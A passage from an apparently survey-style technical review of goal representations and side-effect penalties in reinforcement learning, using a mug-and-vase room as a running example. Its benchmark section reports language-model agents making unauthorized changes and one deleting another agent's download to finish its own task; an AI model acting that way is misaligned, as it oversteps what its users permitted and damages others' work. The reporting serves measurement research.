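| Same, but mug on windowsill | 10 in both cases | different | may merge them | must separate them |

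An action-sufficient code can omit the lamp for the first 8 steps, as long as it includes the lamp when the robot has to decide whether to switch it off. If the reward depends only on the mug, the direct route is the best way to reach all three versions of the shelf goal, so either kind of code can omit the vase.

#### Training the code with the policy

As a remedy, Hyeon and colleagues propose training the encoder together with the low-level policy by maximizing the probability that the policy gives to good recorded actions. They prove that if the training loss is within ε of its lowest possible value, I(A; G | S, Z) is at most ε. The proof assumes that the actions come from the best policy, but the experiments use ordinary recordings and give more weight to actions that appear to make progress.

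They first tested the idea in a 4 × 4 grid with two cubes, which is small enough to calculate every quantity exactly. Across many codes, success followed action sufficiency much more closely than value sufficiency. A code containing only the directions to the target did well, although the return can't be predicted from it.

On OGBench, they replaced the value-based code in a version of HIQL and left the rest of the method unchanged. GCIQL, a single policy that receives the raw goal, provides a comparison:

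| Task | Two levels, code trained on returns | Two levels, code trained on actions | Single policy, raw goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cubes | 26% | 42% | 69% |
| Three cubes | 16% | 41% | 30% |
| Four cubes | 1% | 28% | 1% |
| Scene with several objects | 56% | 78% | 53% |
| Cubes, camera images | 5% | 53% | 1% |
| Scene, camera images | 23% | 53% | 10% |

The new code did better in every row, though the image results come from only three training runs. The single policy still clearly performed better with two cubes, so the second level probably hurts performance on that task more than a better code helps.

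In a separate test, Hyeon and colleagues gave low-level policies correct subgoals from a planner. Policies that used the value-based code still did much worse on cube tasks, even though the learned returns nearly always rose along the correct route. This supports their claim that the code had lost information the policy needed.

Keeping all the information isn't best either. With raw subgoals, the two-level method succeeded 27% of the time with two cubes and 23% with three. Hyeon and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant detail, which makes subgoals harder for the high-level policy to predict. They didn't test Park and colleagues' representation, which had raised success on the cube tasks, so their results don't show that this representation loses information about actions.

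### A test with exact distances

If distances make a good goal representation, exact distances should work better than a network's estimates. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (Sakib et al., preprint, September 2026) tests this in OGBench mazes, where a search of the map gives the true distances. Sakib and colleagues replaced Park and colleagues' learned code with exact distances from up to 256 landmarks and changed nothing else.

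There was no statistically distinguishable difference in six of nine comparisons. Exact distances did better in two of the others, by 6.4 and 19.5 percentage points, and worse in the third, by 8.2. Most comparisons had five to eight training runs for each code, but one had only two. Some of the differences have large uncertainty. In one of the six comparisons with no distinguishable difference, the plausible range runs from −18.8 to +34.1 points.

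In the large maze with a four-legged robot, the most revealing kind of corruption left nearby distances almost intact but added so much noise to the longest ones that it partly reversed their order. GCIVL lost 6.4 points and contrastive RL lost 5.1, and neither loss was statistically significant. Sakib and colleagues then replaced the distances with random numbers, fixed for each cell of the maze, and GCIVL did as well as before:

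| Goal code | Description of the robot's own position | GCIVL success |
|---|---|---|
| Raw goal | coordinates | 15.7% |
| Learned dual representation | coordinates | 32.2% |
| Exact distances | coordinates | 30.0% |
| Random numbers for each cell | coordinates | 31.9% |
| Raw goal | coordinates plus position features | 71.0% |
| Learned dual representation | coordinates plus position features | 83.9% |

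The position features are 256 sines and cosines of random combinations of the robot's x and y coordinates. They make places easier for the network to tell apart, though they add no new information. They more than doubled success with both the raw goal and the learned dual representation. Even a table assigning random numbers to each cell did 39.6 points better when it encoded the robot's position than when it encoded the goal's.

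This fits the rest of the evidence better than it first appears to. The random code, the exact distances and the corrupted distances all identify the goal's cell, so the experiment changed the form of that information without removing it. In Hyeon and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the value-based code could lose the information itself. With numerical states and the same two algorithms, Park and colleagues also found no average gain in navigation. Their average gains in that setting came from arm tasks, for which Sakib and colleagues had no exact distances.

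In this maze, the learned dual representation still adds about 13 points to the success rate when the robot has its position features. Without them, it doubles the success rate achieved with raw goals, but so does the random code.

More accurate distances may still be useful in mazes, but the standard network, which joins the state and the goal code into one list, may be unable to use them. Sakib and colleagues instead tried cross-attention, which lets the network select landmark distances based on the robot's state. With cross-attention in both the policy and the value network, success rose from 30% to 63% with exact distances, but only from 32% to 36% with learned ones. It isn't clear why exact distances helped so much, because a cross-attention policy they examined attended to landmarks near the goal without working out shortest paths.

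All these tests used deterministic mazes, and the agents received numerical states instead of images. On two robot-arm tasks, cross-attention with the learned code gave no improvement, and on one of them it was significantly worse than the standard network. The position features also need a pair of coordinates that locates the agent, which an arm surrounded by objects doesn't have.

OGBench scores these maze tasks by the robot's location, so the exact and random codes, which specify only a cell of the maze, can't lower the score by omitting the robot's pose. The mazes also contain nothing that the robot could break, so this experiment can't show whether it matters if a goal code leaves out a fragile object such as a vase.

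## Choosing which features should count

A goal representation learned from images or step counts keeps whichever features its training rewards, so it may leave out an object that matters, such as a vase. A person who knows which features matter can specify them directly. Eppe and colleagues do this with masks over coordinates, and Hara and Suzuki do it by adding losses to a world model, but both methods need the true value of every chosen feature. Other methods need only the name of an object, some examples of the finished task, or answers to questions about pairs of images.

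### Comparing pairs of images

Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Controllable Behavior*, use questions such as "In which image is the door opened wider?" Nobody has to measure the door. If f_k(s) is the true value of attribute k in image s, the label for a pair of images is

y_k = 1 if f_k(s₁) < f_k(s₂), and 0 otherwise.

The method turns these labels into a distance:

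1. The user lists the attributes and marks the ones that matter for the robot's tasks.
2. A generator network learns to turn lists of random numbers into images, while a discriminator network tries to tell its pairs of images from the labelled pairs. This pushes the generator to use a separate number for each labelled attribute.
3. An encoder e learns to recover those numbers from an image. Ideally, each number in its latent changes with one attribute and no other, which researchers call a disentangled latent.
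4. The robot practises on random goals z_g within the range of the marked numbers. Its reward is −‖e_I(s′) − z_g‖², where e_I(s′) contains only the marked numbers.

If the user marks only the mug's position, the vase and the lamp don't affect this reward, so the robot gets no extra reward for avoiding the direct route. The policy's input may well still include information about the vase, because it is an ordinary autoencoder's code for the whole image.

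Lee and colleagues tested the method on a simulated arm that pushed objects, picked them up and opened doors. In a scene with three objects, they measured how closely individual latent dimensions correlated with true positions. For a variational autoencoder, the highest correlation was 0.95 with the x position of the arm's hand, but only 0.12 with that of the object to be pushed. With weak supervision, the correlations were 0.98 for the hand and 0.96 for the object.

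The robot also learned faster than it did with hindsight experience replay, RIG or SkewFit, a method like RIG that practises more often on rare goals. The gap grew with more objects and more varied lighting. Most of the advantage seems to come from better practice goals. When SkewFit kept its own goals but took its reward from the disentangled latent, it improved only slightly, and only on harder tasks.

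About 1,024 labelled pairs were enough for good performance on every task, and on the easiest one, 128 were enough to beat SkewFit. Each pair needs an answer for each attribute, so a scene with nine attributes could require 9,216 answers. But the method also worked when Lee and colleagues labelled only the attributes that mattered, which would reduce the total to 2,048 answers if there were two. Even a small share of wrong answers did harm. The correlations averaged about 0.8 with 5% of the answers wrong, and between 0.6 and 0.75 with 10% wrong. On photographs of a real arm with five blocks, labelled by a person, they ranged from 0.51 to 0.75, but Lee and colleagues didn't train a policy on the real arm.

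#### The reviewers' objections

In the paper's published reviews (NeurIPS, 2020), one reviewer's main concern was that nearly all the relevant attributes were positions and angles, for which Euclidean distance makes sense, whereas it might not for colour. Colour was labelled in some of the tasks, but the success test never depended on it. The reviewer also pointed out that nothing in the encoder's training refers to Euclidean distance, and was still curious about colour after reading the authors' reply.

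The second point matters even for positions, because the labels contain only the order of the images. Suppose the mugs in the training images are spread evenly along a table 100 cm wide. The generator draws its numbers from a standard normal distribution, so with a perfectly trained encoder, the latent for the mug's position would have that distribution too. Moving the mug from 50 to 60 cm would then change the latent by 0.25, while moving it from 89 to 99 cm would change it by 1.10. Because the reward squares these distances, the penalty for the same 10 cm error would be about 19 times larger near the edge. The reported correlations can't rule this out, since a latent stretched this way would still have a correlation of 0.98 with the true position.

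Another reviewer asked whether the gains came from the disentangled latent or from the user's choice of attributes. The experiments don't fully separate the two, because the competing methods weren't given the attributes the user chose. A third reviewer noted that the user still has to decide which questions to ask, which Lee and colleagues acknowledge.

Even a user who asks about the vase may learn little from random pairs. If 1 image in 100 shows a broken vase, only about 20 of 1,024 pairs compare a broken vase with a whole one, so the user would have to include such pairs deliberately.

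#### Giving position its own code

*Weakly Supervised Disentangled Representation for Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Qian, You and colleagues, 2022) links the latent more reliably to position. The training labels indicate only which attributes two images share. The encoder represents a cup with 49 numbers for shape, 49 for colour and 2 for position. Swapping the colour codes of two cups of the same colour should change neither image, so training penalizes any change. The decoder draws the cup in the middle of the table and then uses the two position numbers to move it into place, so those numbers correspond to actual shifts in the image. The reward is the negative L1 distance between the current and goal positions.

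In simulation, the robot pushed familiar cups to within 1 cm of their targets in 85% of trials, and cups with new shapes and colours in 84%. RIG succeeded in 16% and 5% respectively, and a policy with access to the true coordinates succeeded in 89%. On a real arm, the method succeeded in 73% of 30 trials with familiar cups and 70% of 30 with new ones.

This method ignores a vase even more thoroughly than Lee and colleagues' method does. The policy receives only four numbers, two for the cup's position and two for its target. A penalty for broken vases would not be enough to protect a vase that stood somewhere different each time, because the policy could not locate it. The decoder also pastes the cup onto a fixed picture of the background, so it cannot draw a vase that changes. Qian and colleagues describe separating several objects as an unsolved problem.

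### Marking the target object

A user can also name a target object and have a detector find it. Shahriar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, run a detector on every camera image to produce a mask, an image in which the pixels in a box around the target are 1 and all others are 0. The policy receives the mask along with the camera image. Because the mask for a banana looks much like the mask for a cup, the policy can apply what it learned with one object to another.

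The mask can also supply the reward. The camera is on the robot's arm, so the target fills more of the image as the arm approaches. If R′ is the fraction of pixels inside the mask, the reward for each step is

R = 2/(1 + e^(−10R′)) − 1.

This gives 0.05 when the mask covers 1% of the image, 0.46 at 10% and 0.99 at 50%. Shahriar and colleagues subtract 1 at every step, so waiting always lowers the total reward, and add 5 on arrival. In simulation, arrival still means coming within 10 cm of the target, so the system needs a measured distance to end an episode.

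Simulated arms learned to reach 15 everyday objects and were tested on those and on 5 new ones. Policies given masks succeeded 99.9% of the time on both groups. Policies given the target's true position succeeded 98.9% of the time on the familiar objects and 98.8% on the new ones. Policies given a picture of the target, a text embedding or an identity code learned poorly. These comparisons used an ordinary distance reward, so they concern only the policy's input. In a separate experiment, the reward based on mask size worked about as well as the distance reward.

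Masks helped more when the robot had to pick the object up. The policy then earned the mask reward only if the mask lay between the gripper's fingers, which encouraged the arm to line up its grasp. Nine of 11 training runs with masks reached over 90% success, compared with 2 of 11 for policies given the target's position and a distance reward. In the failed runs, the gripper hovered near the object without grasping it.

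A policy trained in simulation also worked on a real arm, coming within 15 cm of familiar objects in 96% of trials and of new objects in 92%, though 15 cm is a loose tolerance for a robot that has to touch a mug. Another arm learned from scratch in the real world using the Detic detector. Training failed with a different detector, Grounding DINO, because it often marked things that weren't the target, and the agent pursued the reward from those false masks.

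Everything outside the mask is a free feature. The simulated tables held three to five objects, but the success test for reaching checked only the distance from the gripper to the target, so an arm could have scored 100% while knocking the other objects onto the floor. Much of what is inside the mask is free too, since the box doesn't record whether a cup is upright or full. Shahriar and colleagues mention that the box can't specify whether the robot should reach for the handle or the middle of the cup.

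Disturbing other objects can even increase the reward. Suppose a vase hides half of the mug from the camera and the detector's box covers only the visible half. The mask might then fill 2% of the image instead of 4%. Knocking the vase aside would raise the reward from 0.10 to 0.20 per step, even if the arm got no closer to the mug.

### Fitting a distribution to examples

*DisCo RL* (Nasiriany, Pong et al., 2021) replaces the goal state with a probability distribution over states, p_g(s), and gives the agent a reward of log p_g(s) at each step. This can express any reward r(s) that depends only on the state, because if p_g(s) is proportional to e^(r(s)), then log p_g(s) equals r(s) plus a constant. An ordinary goal puts all the probability on one state, and a goal that ignores a feature gives every value of that feature the same probability.

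The user supplies 30 to 50 examples of states in which the task is complete, without showing how to get there. The simplest version of the method calculates their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ and uses a normal distribution. Leaving out a constant, the reward is then −½d², where

d² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ).

The quantity d is the Mahalanobis distance. When the features vary independently, d² is the sum of each feature's squared error divided by its variance across the examples, so a feature that varies a lot counts for little.

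Suppose every example of the room has the mug in its place and a whole vase, but the lamp is on in half of them. We can write a whole vase or a lit lamp as 1, and a broken vase or an unlit lamp as 0:

| Feature | Mean | Variance | Contribution to d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5²/0.25 = 1, whether on or off |
| Vase | 1 | 0, raised to 0.01 | 0 if whole, 1²/0.01 = 100 if broken |

The formula divides by variance, so the vase's variance of zero has to be raised. Both lamp settings carry the same penalty, so the agent can leave the lamp in either one. The vase is protected even though nobody mentioned it or chose a weight for it.

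How much each lamp setting contributes depends on how often it appears in the examples. If the lamp were on in 90% of them, leaving it on would contribute 0.11 and turning it off would contribute 9, even if the user would accept either.

Dividing by the variance also solves the problem of mixed units. Converting an angle from radians to degrees makes the error about 57 times as large and the variance about 57² times as large, so d² stays the same. But Nasiriany and colleagues also set entries of Σ⁻¹ between −0.25 and 0.25 to zero, which removes any independent feature with a variance above 4. A position with a standard deviation of 10 cm therefore stays in the distance if it is measured in metres (variance 0.01) but drops out if it is measured in centimetres (variance 100).

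#### How much a broken vase costs

How well the vase is protected depends partly on how precisely the examples place the mug. The agent receives the reward at every step, so breaking the vase lowers the reward by 50 per step for the rest of the episode. Suppose the episode lasts 50 steps without discounting, and the mug starts 100 cm from its place and gets closer at a steady rate on each route. The mug arrives 2 steps sooner by the direct route than by the middle route.

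| Standard deviation of the mug's position in the examples | Saved by the direct route | Approximate cost of the broken vase | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cm | 820 | 2,200 | middle route |
| 1 cm | 3,300 | 2,200 | direct route |

The robot breaks the vase when the examples of where to put the mug are more careful, because every moment with the mug out of place then carries a larger penalty. A planner that scored only the final state would leave the vase intact with either set of examples.

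#### Relations, alternatives and experiments

The covariance can also record relations between features. If a mug and its saucer appear in many places across the examples, but their relative position varies by only about 1 cm, moving both by 20 cm might add only 1 to d². Moving the mug alone by 10 cm would add about 100.

A single normal distribution works badly when several different outcomes are acceptable. If half the examples have the mug on one shelf and half on another, the mean is halfway between them, which may be in mid-air. Nasiriany and colleagues therefore also tried a mixture of four normal distributions, on a task where any of four locations was acceptable. For camera images, they fitted a normal distribution in an autoencoder's latent space.

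They tested each version on a separate simulated task. In the task most like the room, an arm had to put a red block in a box and ignore three other blocks. All three versions did better than VICE, which trains a classifier to recognize successful states, and often performed almost as well as an agent given the true reward. VICE may have done worse because it had so few examples, since its designers had used hundreds or thousands.

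One policy can also pursue a series of distributions. Nasiriany and colleagues had a robot put four blocks in their places by giving it a separate distribution for each block, calculated from the desired final state. This worked much better than hindsight experience replay aimed directly at the final state, although that method didn't receive the examples of completed subtasks. Each set of examples had one particular block in its final place. If the other blocks varied freely in those examples, the robot would have little reason to keep the first block in place while it moved the second.

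A large variance can reflect uncertainty about the goal rather than the user's indifference. *Planning under Uncertainty to Goal Distributions* (2020) notes that normal distributions can describe this uncertainty, for instance when an agent has to catch a moving object. The object's position then has a large variance because the agent doesn't know where the object will be, but the agent still has to reach the actual position to catch it. The weights that Nair and colleagues tried in RIG similarly came from the encoder's uncertainty about an image.

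### Features that nobody mentioned

By default, image comparisons and object masks ignore a feature that the user never thought about, but a fitted distribution holds it at its usual value if it stayed the same across the examples.

| Feature of the room | Marked attributes (mug only) | Mask around the mug | Distribution fitted to examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase, whole in every example | ignored | ignored | kept whole |
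| Lamp, on in half the examples | ignored | ignored | ignored |
| Blinds, open in every example by coincidence | ignored | ignored | kept open |
| Crack in the vase, missing from the state description | ignored | ignored | ignored |

The protection in the last column covers only features in the state. In Nasiriany and colleagues' experiments with numerical states, the state listed the positions of the relevant objects, so disturbing a vase that wasn't on the list would not have been penalized. With images, the vase would be protected only if the autoencoder's compressed representation kept information about it.

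If the user took all the examples on one sunny morning, this default would penalize a robot working in the evening as much for closed blinds as for a broken vase. The robot might open the blinds or, if it couldn't, break the vase to save time. Some of these coincidences are likely even with varied examples, because a feature that is in its usual state 95% of the time has a 21% chance of being in that state in all 30 examples.

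In a large room, some combinations of features unavoidably stay constant across the examples. Thirty examples can vary in at most 29 independent directions, so if the state has 100 features, at least 71 independent combinations of them don't vary. Raising the variances of these combinations to 0.01 makes the robot preserve all of them. Collecting more examples helps. Treating the features as independent also helps, but it gives up relations such as the one between the mug and its saucer.

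The clock is less of a problem. Suppose the examples come from around 10:25 one morning, with a standard deviation of 15 minutes, and the robot works at 16:25 that day. The clock adds about 576 to d² for every plan, so it hardly changes the robot's choice. But a goal test with a fixed tolerance would fail unless someone removed the clock.

Both defaults require some foresight. With image comparisons or a mask, the user has to think of everything that could be damaged, while with examples, the user has to vary everything that doesn't matter. If the user forgets to include the vase in a mask, the robot may break it and still have a perfect success rate. If the user forgets to vary the blinds in the examples, the robot is more likely to do something the user notices, such as stopping to open them.

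A fitted distribution also preserves the state of the room in the examples, which may differ from the state the robot finds. If the user has since moved the vase to another table, the robot will count it as misplaced and may try to carry it back. To leave the vase alone, the robot would need to compare the room with how it was when the task began.

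## Measuring and penalising damage outside the goal

Comparing a room before and after a task reveals changes that the goal didn't require. Researchers use such comparisons to measure how much damage finished agents cause that isn't reflected in their success rate. They also use the comparisons to add a penalty to the reward, so that training discourages the damage.

### Scoring what was already in place

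*Visual Room Rearrangement* (Weihs, Deitke and colleagues, 2021) introduces a simulated test in which an agent must restore a room that is already mostly correct. The agent first walks through the room for up to 250 steps to see how it should look. The researchers then remove the agent, move or open one to five objects, and send the agent back to undo the changes. An average room has about 16 objects that the agent can pick up and 10 that it can only open or close, so it could disturb many more objects than it needs to fix.

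Let M_start be the set of misplaced objects when the agent returns, and M_end the set of misplaced objects when it finishes. The main score, "% Fixed Strict", is

- 0 if M_end contains any object that is not in M_start,
- 1 − |M_end| / |M_start| otherwise.

The plain "% Fixed" score is the share of misplaced objects that the agent puts right, whatever else it does. If a robot returns four misplaced objects to their places and breaks a vase on the way, it gets 100% on the plain score and 0% on the strict one. Nobody has to name the vase in advance, because the strict score covers every object the simulator lists.

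A broken object always counts as misplaced. An object the agent can pick up counts as in place if the overlap between its bounding box and the target box is at least half of the space the two boxes cover together. A vase that has slid sideways by a third of its width therefore still counts as in place, and so does an upside-down mug. Water on the floor doesn't count as damage, since the state records only each object's pose, openness and bounding box, and whether it is broken.

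The strict score can't fall below zero, so after the first disturbed object, further damage doesn't lower it. Weihs and colleagues also report the objects' total distance from their goal states at the end, divided by the total at the start. An agent that does nothing scores 1. The agent with the best strict score on unfamiliar rooms, 8.9%, averaged 1.04, so on average it left objects slightly further from their goal states than it found them.

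That agent had an easier version of the task, in which it saw the current room and the goal room side by side. When agents had to remember the goal room, the best strict score was 1.4%. *A Simple Approach for Visual Rearrangement* (Trabucco, Sigurdsson and colleagues, 2022) scored much higher by building a 3D map of each version of the room and moving only objects whose positions differed by more than 5 cm. *SplatR* (Arjun P S, Melnik and Nandi, 2024) went further by using a 3D model of the goal room that the robot can view from its current position.

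| Method | Goal room | % Fixed Strict | Rooms fully restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weihs and colleagues, best agent | visible throughout | 8.9% | 3.2% |
| Weihs and colleagues, best agent | from memory | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| Trabucco and colleagues | from memory | 16.6% | 4.7% |
| SplatR | from memory | 36.4% | 3.8% |

SplatR's plain score was 38.9%, only about 2.6 points above its strict one. Arjun P S and colleagues conclude that the robot rarely mistakes a correctly placed object for a misplaced one. But they tested only 26 episodes, compared with 1,000 for Trabucco and colleagues, so the whole gap could come from one episode in which the robot fixed two of three objects and disturbed another. SplatR also never tries to open or close anything, so it can't do damage that way, but it can't fully restore a room where a door is in the wrong position either. A newer method, presented in *Trial-Oriented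 Visual Rearrangement* (Liu, 2025), also restores changes in objects' appearance.

### Listing the changes a user allows

The strict score requires a complete goal state. Someone who asks an office assistant to answer an email doesn't supply one, and the assistant can do a lot of damage while answering it.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) presents SABench, a benchmark of 201 tasks in which a language-model agent works with email, a calendar and support tickets. An ordinary benchmark specifies a starting state and a test of the final state. SABench adds an authorization set A, a list of the changes the user has permitted. Each entry gives the tool, the action, the item and the fields that the agent may change, and whether the change reaches anyone outside the organisation. If W is the set of changes the agent made, its collateral damage is

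W \ A,

the changes in W that are not in A. The only unlisted change that the benchmark allows is marking an email as read while dealing with it.

In one task, the user asks for a reply to a client's email complaining about a technical fault. The set A contains a reply to that email, addressed to its sender. Four of the 11 models tested replied to the client and then commented on an open support ticket about the same fault. Their runs pass the final-state test because the reply exists, but fail the authorization check because nobody asked for the comment.

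For such a task, the benchmark's designers have to settle questions that a final-state test leaves open, because that test allows any change outside the goal. They have to decide, for example, whether the agent may send guests new invitations when the user moves a meeting, and whether permission to cancel one meeting extends to the weekly series. Since an authorization set forbids every change it doesn't include, the designers have to foresee every legitimate way of doing the task, though they don't have to foresee what an agent might damage.

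The check also covers each step, not only the result. An agent that cancels a meeting and then recreates it has made two unauthorized changes, even if the calendar looks the same afterwards. Similarly, a robot that switched a lamp on and off again would fail, even though its final state matches the goal exactly. The movement of the clock on the wall would not make the robot fail, because only the agent's own actions count.

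Each model attempted each task once, for 2,211 runs. The agents met their goals in 89.2% of the runs, and 12.8% of those successful runs included an unauthorized change. Of these 252 runs, 192 were on 45 tasks with ambiguous requests, such as an instruction to forward Alice's email when Alice has sent two that fit the description. The agent is supposed to ask which one the user means, so A is empty. These tasks also have no goal condition, so every run on them counts as a success. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorized change, which is a better estimate of how often agents make an unrequested change while completing a task.

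Success rates are a poor guide to which models overstep. DeepSeek V3.2 met 87.6% of its goals and GPT-5.4 met 88.1%, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorized changes in 23.9% of all its runs, compared with 7.5% for GPT-5.4. On 115 of the tasks, GPT-5.4 was also told to stop and ask before sending anything outside the organisation or changing anything the user hadn't named. This instruction cut its rate of unauthorized changes from 18.3% to 5.2%, but also cut its success rate from 95.7% to 79.1%.

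People don't always agree about what a request permits. Three annotators judged 106 possible changes without seeing the benchmark's verdicts. They reached a clear majority on 78, and 72 of those majority judgments matched the benchmark. If only changes visible to outsiders count as damage, the overall rate falls from 15.2% to 7.6%, but the ranking of the models changes only a little.

*CLASHBENCH* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures damage more narrowly, by checking one other task. In each of its 268 cases, someone else's task already holds a resource the agent needs, such as disk space or a meeting room. After the agent finishes, a separate test checks whether the earlier task still works. In 44.5% of runs across 17 models, the agent completed its own task and the earlier one failed. In one of the paper's illustrations, an agent without enough disk space to install a package deletes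 another agent's finished download. The omitted-attributes theorem rests on this kind of exchange, in which an agent takes resources from whatever its objective leaves out.

The 44.5% doesn't estimate how often this happens in daily use, because Xie and colleagues kept only cases in which the two tasks conflict. The test also detects damage only to the bystander it checks, so an agent that left the download alone but deleted the family photographs would pass.

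### Penalizing lost options

A penalty has to do more than detect damage, because some tasks require irreversible changes. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the example of a robot making an omelette, which has to break eggs. They subtract a penalty from the reward at every step, so that the agent receives

r(s_t, a_t) − β d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1}).

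Here s′ is a baseline state, which represents how the world should look apart from the task, and d measures how far the actual state deviates from it. β sets how much the deviation matters. Ideally, β is small enough that the agent will still break eggs to make an omelette, but large enough that it won't break a vase to save a few steps.

Krakovna and colleagues build their measures of deviation from reachability, which they define as

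R(x; y) = max over π of the average of γ_r^N,

where N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y, and γ_r is a discount factor. With γ_r below 1, reachability is another way of writing temporal distance. With γ_r = 1, it is the highest probability of ever getting from x to y, however long that takes.

The simplest penalty is the unreachability of the baseline, 1 − R(s; s′). Like an infinite temporal distance, it can't tell one broken vase from a hundred, because any irreversible change brings it to its maximum of 1. Relative reachability instead measures how many options the agent has lost:

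d_RR(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ_x max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

The sum runs over every state x in the set S. Each state contributes the amount by which it is now harder to reach than it would be from the baseline. States that are now easier to reach contribute nothing.

The difference between unreachability and relative reachability matters in a gridworld where an agent can save time by trapping a crate in a corner. Pushing the crate sideways takes slightly longer but lets the agent move it again later, although the agent then ends up on the other side of it. The agent can't fully reverse either push, so unreachability penalizes both equally, and agents trained with it pushed the crate into the corner. Relative reachability penalizes the corner more because it rules out every state with the crate anywhere else, and agents trained with this penalty chose the longer route.

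### Choosing the baseline

Using the starting state as the baseline can penalise an agent for changes that it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a diner. The agent has to reach a goal square and can get there just as quickly with or without taking the dish off the belt. Once the diner eats the sushi, many states become permanently unreachable. With the starting state as the baseline, relative reachability gave the agent a reason to prevent this, so it took the dish off the belt, which they call interference.

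The inaction baseline compares the world with what it would have been if the agent had done nothing since the start. The diner eats in both versions, so the agent gets no penalty for the meal. It would also get no penalty for a falling petal, which put every plan infinitely far from an exact goal. But this baseline causes problems when the task is to prevent something. In another gridworld, the belt carries a vase towards its destruction, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. The agent lifted the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

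They prefer the stepwise inaction baseline, which they adapt from earlier work by Turner and others. This baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing on its last step only. The agent is penalised once for each change, when it makes the change, so it gains nothing by returning to the baseline later. Some effects are delayed, as when an agent puts a vase on the belt and the vase breaks two steps later. To catch these, the method simulates both versions of the world forward with no further action and compares them along the way.

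With discounted relative reachability, the three baselines led to the following behaviour:

| Gridworld | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi on the belt | takes the diner's dish | leaves it | leaves it |
| Vase on the belt | saves the vase | saves it, then puts it back | saves the vase |
| Crate in the way | avoids the corner | avoids the corner | avoids the corner |

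The stepwise baseline still depends on how inaction is defined. If a robot driving a car on a winding road stops steering, the car crashes. Since the crash would spill any coffee in the car, the robot is not penalised for spilling it while driving. Continuing to follow the road would be a better baseline, but Krakovna and colleagues note that this is hard to define without reference to a particular task.

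The experimental setup also favoured the penalties. For each penalty in each gridworld, the researchers tried eight values of β and kept the one that scored best on a hidden performance measure that accounted for side effects. The results show that a suitable β exists, but a designer who can't measure the damage would need another way to find it. The agent also had a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing, and the method tracked reachability between every pair of states, which is practical only in small worlds.

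### What β has to be to save the vase

In the room with the mug, suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and the goal specifies only the mug's position. The state describes the robot, the mug, the vase and the lamp, but not the clock. We set γ_r = 1 so that only permanent losses count.

The robot can reach every state while the vase is whole. Once the vase breaks, the robot can no longer reach the half of the states in which the vase is whole. The reachability of each of these states falls from 1 to 0, so the average loss over all states, d_RR, is 0.5. With the stepwise baseline, the robot receives a single penalty of 0.5β.

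| Plan | Steps | Penalty | Total cost if β = 2 | Total cost if β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route, vase broken | 6 | 0.5β | 7 | 11 |
| Middle route, lamp left on | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Middle route, lamp switched off | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Detour | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

The vase survives when 6 + 0.5β is greater than 8, so β has to exceed 4. The robot then takes the middle route and leaves the lamp on, because it could always switch the lamp off.

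A suitable β for one baseline may be wrong for another. With the starting-state or inaction baseline, the penalty for the broken vase applies at every step from the break onward. If the vase breaks on the third of the six steps, the robot incurs a penalty of 0.5β four times, for a total of 2β, and any β above 1 is enough to stop the robot from breaking the vase.

With discounting, switching the lamp on incurs a small penalty. It puts the states with the lamp off two steps further away, so with γ_r = 0.99 their reachability falls by at most 1 − 0.99² ≈ 0.02. They make up half of all states, so the penalty is at most about 0.01β. Moving is also penalised, because each step takes the robot further from the places behind it. If those places account for half the states, the penalty for each step is up to about 0.005β. The detour's four extra steps could then add 0.02β, twice the penalty for the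 lamp, in which case no value of β would make the robot prefer the detour.

The robot also has no reason to switch the lamp off afterwards. It was penalised for switching the lamp on, and under the stepwise baseline, switching it off does not cancel that penalty. The same rule that stops an agent from putting a rescued vase back on the belt also stops it from undoing its own side effects.

The penalty grows with the number of broken vases, but each one adds less than the one before. The first makes half of all states unreachable, the second another quarter and the third another eighth. With β = 10, they add 5, 2.5 and 1.25 to the penalty. A robot that can save 2 steps by breaking a vase will therefore leave it intact if at most one other is already broken, but will break it if two are, even if somebody else broke those two.

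### Penalties on an incomplete state

If the state omits the vase, breaking it doesn't change which states the robot can reach, so the penalty is zero for every β and the robot takes the direct route at a cost of 6. A penalty on lost options can protect fragile objects without a list of them, but only if the state description includes them.

Adding detail to the state can weaken the penalty. Suppose the state also records how the broken pieces lie, in 99 possible arrangements, and the robot can sweep them from any arrangement into any other. Only 1 state in 100 then has a whole vase, so the penalty for breaking it is 0.01β, and β has to exceed 200 to stop the robot from doing so. The damage is the same as before, but the description has more ways for a vase to be broken, much as a change of units can make an angle count for more or less in a list of coordinates. Krakovna and colleagues suggest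 giving each state its own weight, which an agent might learn from human feedback, but somebody would then have to judge which states matter.

Estimating reachability from experience can also make the penalty too small. In the gridworld experiments, the method assumed that the agent couldn't get from one state to another until it had seen a path between them. It therefore treated a newly broken vase as irreversible, which erred on the side of caution. A neural network has no such default. If no vase broke in its training data, it may treat the damage as reversible, an error that a learned temporal distance can also make. The penalty would then be close to zero, even though the state includes the vase.

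For larger worlds, Krakovna and colleagues propose calculating the penalty over a sample of representative states. The penalty for each kind of damage would then depend on the sample. If 90% of the sampled states had a whole vase and the robot could reach all of them beforehand, the penalty for breaking the vase would be 0.9β. If the sample came from a different room without a vase, there might be no penalty for breaking the vase in this room.

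### Keeping other goals attainable

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replace the list of states with a set ℛ of other reward functions that the agent might have had. Krakovna and colleagues write their measure as

d_AU(s; s′) = (1/|ℛ|) Σ_r |V_r(s′) − V_r(s)|,

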